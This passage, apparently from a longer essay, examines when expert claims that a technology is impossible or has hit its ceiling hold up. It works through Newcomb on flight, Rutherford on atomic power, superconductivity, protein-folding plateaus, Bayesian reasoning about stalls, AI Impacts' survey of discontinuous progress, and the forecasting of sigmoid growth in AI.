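The comparison also assumes that both machines fly at the same speed. Lift is proportional to the wing area times the square of the speed, so a machine twice as large can support eight times the weight by flying 41% faster (4 × 1.41² ≈ 8). Newcomb understood that speed produces lift, but he imagined an aeroplane moving at several hundred feet a second and could not see how the pilot would stop. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, or 44 feet a second, according to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020).

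Newcomb also believed that an aeroplane would drop like a dead weight if its engine failed. But it can glide down, and the German engineer Otto Lilienthal made about 2,000 glides before he died in 1896. When Newcomb asked what existing materials could achieve, he considered steam and electric engines, whereas the Wrights built a light petrol engine. In 1911, after a pilot flew from St. Louis to New York, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* pointed out that his machine had not required any newly discovered force or material.

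Newcomb thought the 20th century might reveal natural forces that would carry people between continents faster than any bird. He called flight impossible only with existing materials and methods, and to support that claim he needed to rule out every way of combining them. He compared flight to trisecting an angle, but he had ruled out only one way of enlarging a machine, whereas Wantzel had ruled out every construction with ruler and compass.

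### Rutherford's remark about atomic power

Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, spoke to the British Association in Leicester on 11 September 1933. The Times reported him as saying that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine" (quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). Nature carried the same warning in *Atomic Transmutation* (1933).

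According to the Times report, Rutherford was discussing a particular process, in which physicists fired protons at atoms. Some protons released far more energy than they carried, but most missed. Suppose accelerating a proton takes one unit of energy, a hit releases 30 units, and one proton in a million hits. The physicists then use a million units to get back 30. Rutherford concluded that, on average, nobody could expect to gain energy this way.

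He was right about proton beams. Backreaction compares the idea to running an engine on antimatter made in a particle accelerator. But he wrongly assumed that people would have to supply a new particle for every atom they transformed. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. If each split causes two more, about 80 rounds are enough to split every atom in a kilogram of uranium.

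Physicists had known about the neutron since 1932, and the report in Nature predicted that it would be a very powerful weapon of research. According to a reader of Backreaction, who cites Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb, Rutherford's remark bothered the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of a chain reaction later in 1933 while waiting at a London traffic light. Chemists discovered that uranium splits in 1938, and a team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942.

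The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford suspected neutrons might release atomic energy, and discouraged the idea because he feared a terrible weapon. Another Backreaction reader doubts that a scientist would suppress a great discovery for that reason. If Jenkin is right, we can learn nothing from Rutherford's remark about how well experts judge what is possible.

Newspapers made the claim sound stronger. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), a short report in New Zealand's *Otago Daily Times*, reported that experiments had proved the hopes of atomic energy to be moonshine. It didn't mention protons, so a reader would have taken a judgment about one method for a judgment about all of them.

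### When a calculated limit fails

A claim of impossibility based on theory can be wrong too. Superconductors carry electricity with no resistance when cold enough. Grace writes that physicists thought a successful 1957 theory ruled out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin (−243 °C). In 1986 researchers found a ceramic that superconducted at about that temperature. A year later another ceramic passed 90 kelvin, and by 1988 the record was around 125 kelvin.

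The theory explained how vibrations in a material help electrons pair up. The 30 kelvin limit came from estimates of how strong that effect could be, based on the metals and alloys physicists had studied. The limit clearly did not apply to the ceramics, though physicists still disagree about what makes electrons pair up in them.

Shannon's limit has never failed in this way because he derived it from a mathematical description of the line, and it holds for any real line that matches that description. The figure of 30 kelvin depended on facts about materials, including ones nobody had made yet. Lorenz's limit on weather forecasts also depends on a fact about the world, how fast small errors grow in the real atmosphere, so an experiment can call it into question.

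### Why a plateau is weak evidence

Performance can stop rising long before it reaches a limit. Grace notes that after the Egyptians built their tallest pyramid, nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years, until Lincoln Cathedral in 1311. In 1889, the Eiffel Tower reached about twice the pyramid's height.

A record can stand because nobody wants to pay to beat it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes how each generation of aircraft engines raised the airspeed record until it reached its limit and a better type replaced it. The record has stood at about 3,500 km an hour since 1976 because no country has had enough reason to develop the next type. Demand can also explain a sudden rise. In the First World War, Germany built a gun that fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record Grace knows of was about one mile. She suggests such a gun may have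 been feasible for some time but not worth building, because it was too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city.

In other fields, many people try hard for years and still make little progress. Proteins are long chains of molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and biologists want to predict the shape from the chain's sequence. Every two years since 1994, research groups have competed to predict shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Predictions are scored from 0 to 100, and the organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

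From 2006 to 2016, the best group's typical score on the hardest proteins stayed at about 40 or below. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, an AI system that learned from known protein structures, scored nearly 60 in 2018, and its successor scored 87 in 2020. Someone who saw only the results up to 2016 might have thought 40 was close to the limit.

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on a probability, can show how much a stall like this should change anyone's mind. Suppose you think it equally likely that a field has reached its ceiling and that there is plenty of room above. If it has reached the ceiling, a ten-year stall is certain. If there is room, a stall may happen anyway, say with a probability of 60%, because good new methods are rare. After a ten-year stall, the probability that the field has reached its ceiling is:

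(0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.625

So ten years without progress raise the probability only from 50% to 62.5%. The table shows how the second figure changes with the chance of a stall when there is still room to improve.

| Chance of a ten-year stall if there is room above | Probability of a true ceiling after the stall |
|---|---|
| 90% | 53% |
| 60% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 77% |
| 10% | 91% |

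When progress in a field stalls, that is strong evidence against a large further gain only if somebody would probably have found an improvement had one existed. Somebody is more likely to have found one if many well-funded groups try different methods and quickly learn whether they work. Betting on American football comes closer to these conditions than professional Go did before 2016, when every player learned from much the same human tradition.

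A second ten-year stall is weaker evidence of a ceiling than the first if both have the same cause. If the two stalls were independent, the second would raise the probability of a true ceiling to 74%. But if progress depends on one missing method, the chance of a second stall after the first is perhaps 90% even if further improvement is possible, and the probability of a true ceiling rises only to 65%.

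The conclusion also depends on how likely a ceiling seemed before the stall. Biologists had good reason to think that protein predictions could improve. In the early 1960s the biochemist Christian Anfinsen showed that a protein can fold itself again after losing its shape, so the sequence must contain most of the information needed to predict the shape. A biologist who therefore gave a ceiling near 40 only a 10% chance should have raised that to about 16% after the stall. Political forecasters have no comparable evidence that today's public information determines next year's events.

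### Mistakes in the other direction

People have more reason to retell a failed claim of impossibility than a sound one. Stories like those of Newcomb and Rutherford can therefore make it seem that experts are usually wrong when they call something impossible. Suppose experts make 100 such claims and 80 are sound. If writers retell half of the 20 failed claims and one in 20 of the sound ones, readers hear about ten failed claims and four sound ones, and conclude that experts are wrong 71% of the time instead of 20%.

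Newcomb gives a little-remembered example of a sound claim that something was impossible. Congress once paid for an expedition to Texas to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. People ridiculed the scientists who called the plan absurd, but the scientists were right that the explosions would not work. Newcomb thought the plan was as foolish as trying to make high tide in New York Harbor by blowing up the water. He also warned against arguing that nothing is impossible because people have seen many wonders. He was wrong about flight, but the warning is sound, since the invention of the telephone is not evidence that a perpetual-motion machine is possible.

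People who expect large gains can also make claims that nobody could prove wrong. No result counts against the claim that it may be possible to do better than the best human forecasters, because even after ten years without progress, someone can say that the right method has not arrived yet. The claim becomes testable once it has a size and a date, such as a 4-point lead over the Metaculus Pros by the end of 2028. David Levy's bet on chess computers had a ten-year deadline, so everyone could agree in 1978 that he had won.

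### How often progress jumps

A systematic search is a better guide than famous stories. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined 38 trends in technology, from the height of buildings to the speed of messages across the Atlantic. It measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a record has been rising by two units a year and then rises by 200 units in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

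The researchers found ten events that clearly put a trend more than 100 years ahead. One was the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from roughly half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained at least one clear jump of more than 100 years.

AI Impacts warns that this is at best a loose upper limit on how common such jumps are, because the researchers chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. The data were also patchy, and the researchers had to judge which jumps clearly broke with the past. Even in these trends, large, clear jumps accounted for only 14% of total progress on average.

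Steady progress can also overcome a supposed limit. AI Impacts looked for sudden jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. It found none in the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the period in which they overtook the world champion, and only one, worth 19 years, in airspeed records from 1903 to 1976. The study can't show how often claims of impossibility fail, because it measured how suddenly progress came, not whether experts had ruled it out.

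Some jumps were easier to foresee than they looked. In 1919 the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for 16 years, but until then none could fly far enough to compete. The record for crossing the ocean would have given no warning by itself, but someone who also followed the range of aeroplanes could have seen the jump coming.

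### Predicting when a growth curve will flatten

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), Alexander argues that forecasters often expect growth or decline to level off too soon. Many people expect AI progress to level off because all growth eventually does, and Alexander accepts that it must. But United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates levelling off, and the rates kept falling. Official forecasts also showed the growth of solar power levelling off too soon. Early in 2026, a team from the Wharton business school fitted a flattening curve to measurements by METR, an organisation that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. Alexander considers this the worst of the three errors because of how the next model released performed.

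One reason for such mistakes is that early data contain almost no information about the limit. A common formula for growth that levels off is:

growth per year = r × x × (1 − x/K)

Here x is the current level, K is the limit and r is the early growth rate. If r is 50% a year and x is 1, x grows by 49.5% a year when K is 100 and by 49.95% when K is 1,000. Few measurements are precise enough to tell these rates apart. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* also notes that the term that slows growth may be invisible at first.

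Alexander says the best way to predict when a trend will end is to understand what drives it. Someone who lacks that understanding should assume the trend will last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law. If rapid AI progress began in 2019, it had lasted seven years by 2026, so he expects about seven more and puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

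The 22% figure depends heavily on its assumptions. It comes from 2/(7 + 2), which is correct if seven years is the median time remaining, meaning that the trend has an even chance of lasting longer. If seven years is instead the mean, the same family of curves gives 40%. Dating the start to 2017, when Alexander thinks AI began to improve dramatically, lowers the 22% to 18%.

A more basic objection is that the rule works only for things that don't wear out or run out. A 90-year-old, for example, will not live another 90 years. If AI progress depends on money, electricity or data that companies are using up, a long run so far could mean that the trend will end soon. The rule was supposed to show whether the trend is approaching a limit, but you would need to know that already to decide whether the rule applies.

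Alexander also chose his examples because forecasters had predicted the end of a trend too early, so we can't use those examples to tell how often forecasters are right. And a trend in AI's general abilities can continue while AI's results on a particular task, such as forecasting elections, level off.

### Six questions to ask

1. Has anyone derived a limit? If the only evidence is that people have failed so far, the claim is at most about present methods.
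2. Do the assumptions behind the limit hold in this case? Check which tools, designs and information the argument covers. Rutherford's reasoning was sound for proton beams and irrelevant to a chain reaction.
3. How far is the best observed performance from the limit? A valid limit gives no reason to expect progress to stop soon if it is a long way off. A reader of the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that the computing power people can fit in a building is much further below its theoretical limit than muscle or steel is.
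4. Do newcomers still overtake the leaders? If they do so with the same information, the earlier leaders were below the ceiling. If the margins keep shrinking, performance may be approaching a limit, or people may be getting the last gains out of one method.
5. Has anyone tried a really different method? A hundred groups that all work in the same way provide less evidence than their number suggests.
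6. What result would settle the matter, and by when? The taxi firm's manager could agree that he is wrong if software with the same information gets 94 rides in 100 right over the next 1,000 rides. Anyone who tells him that 90 can be beaten should be equally willing to name a score and a date.
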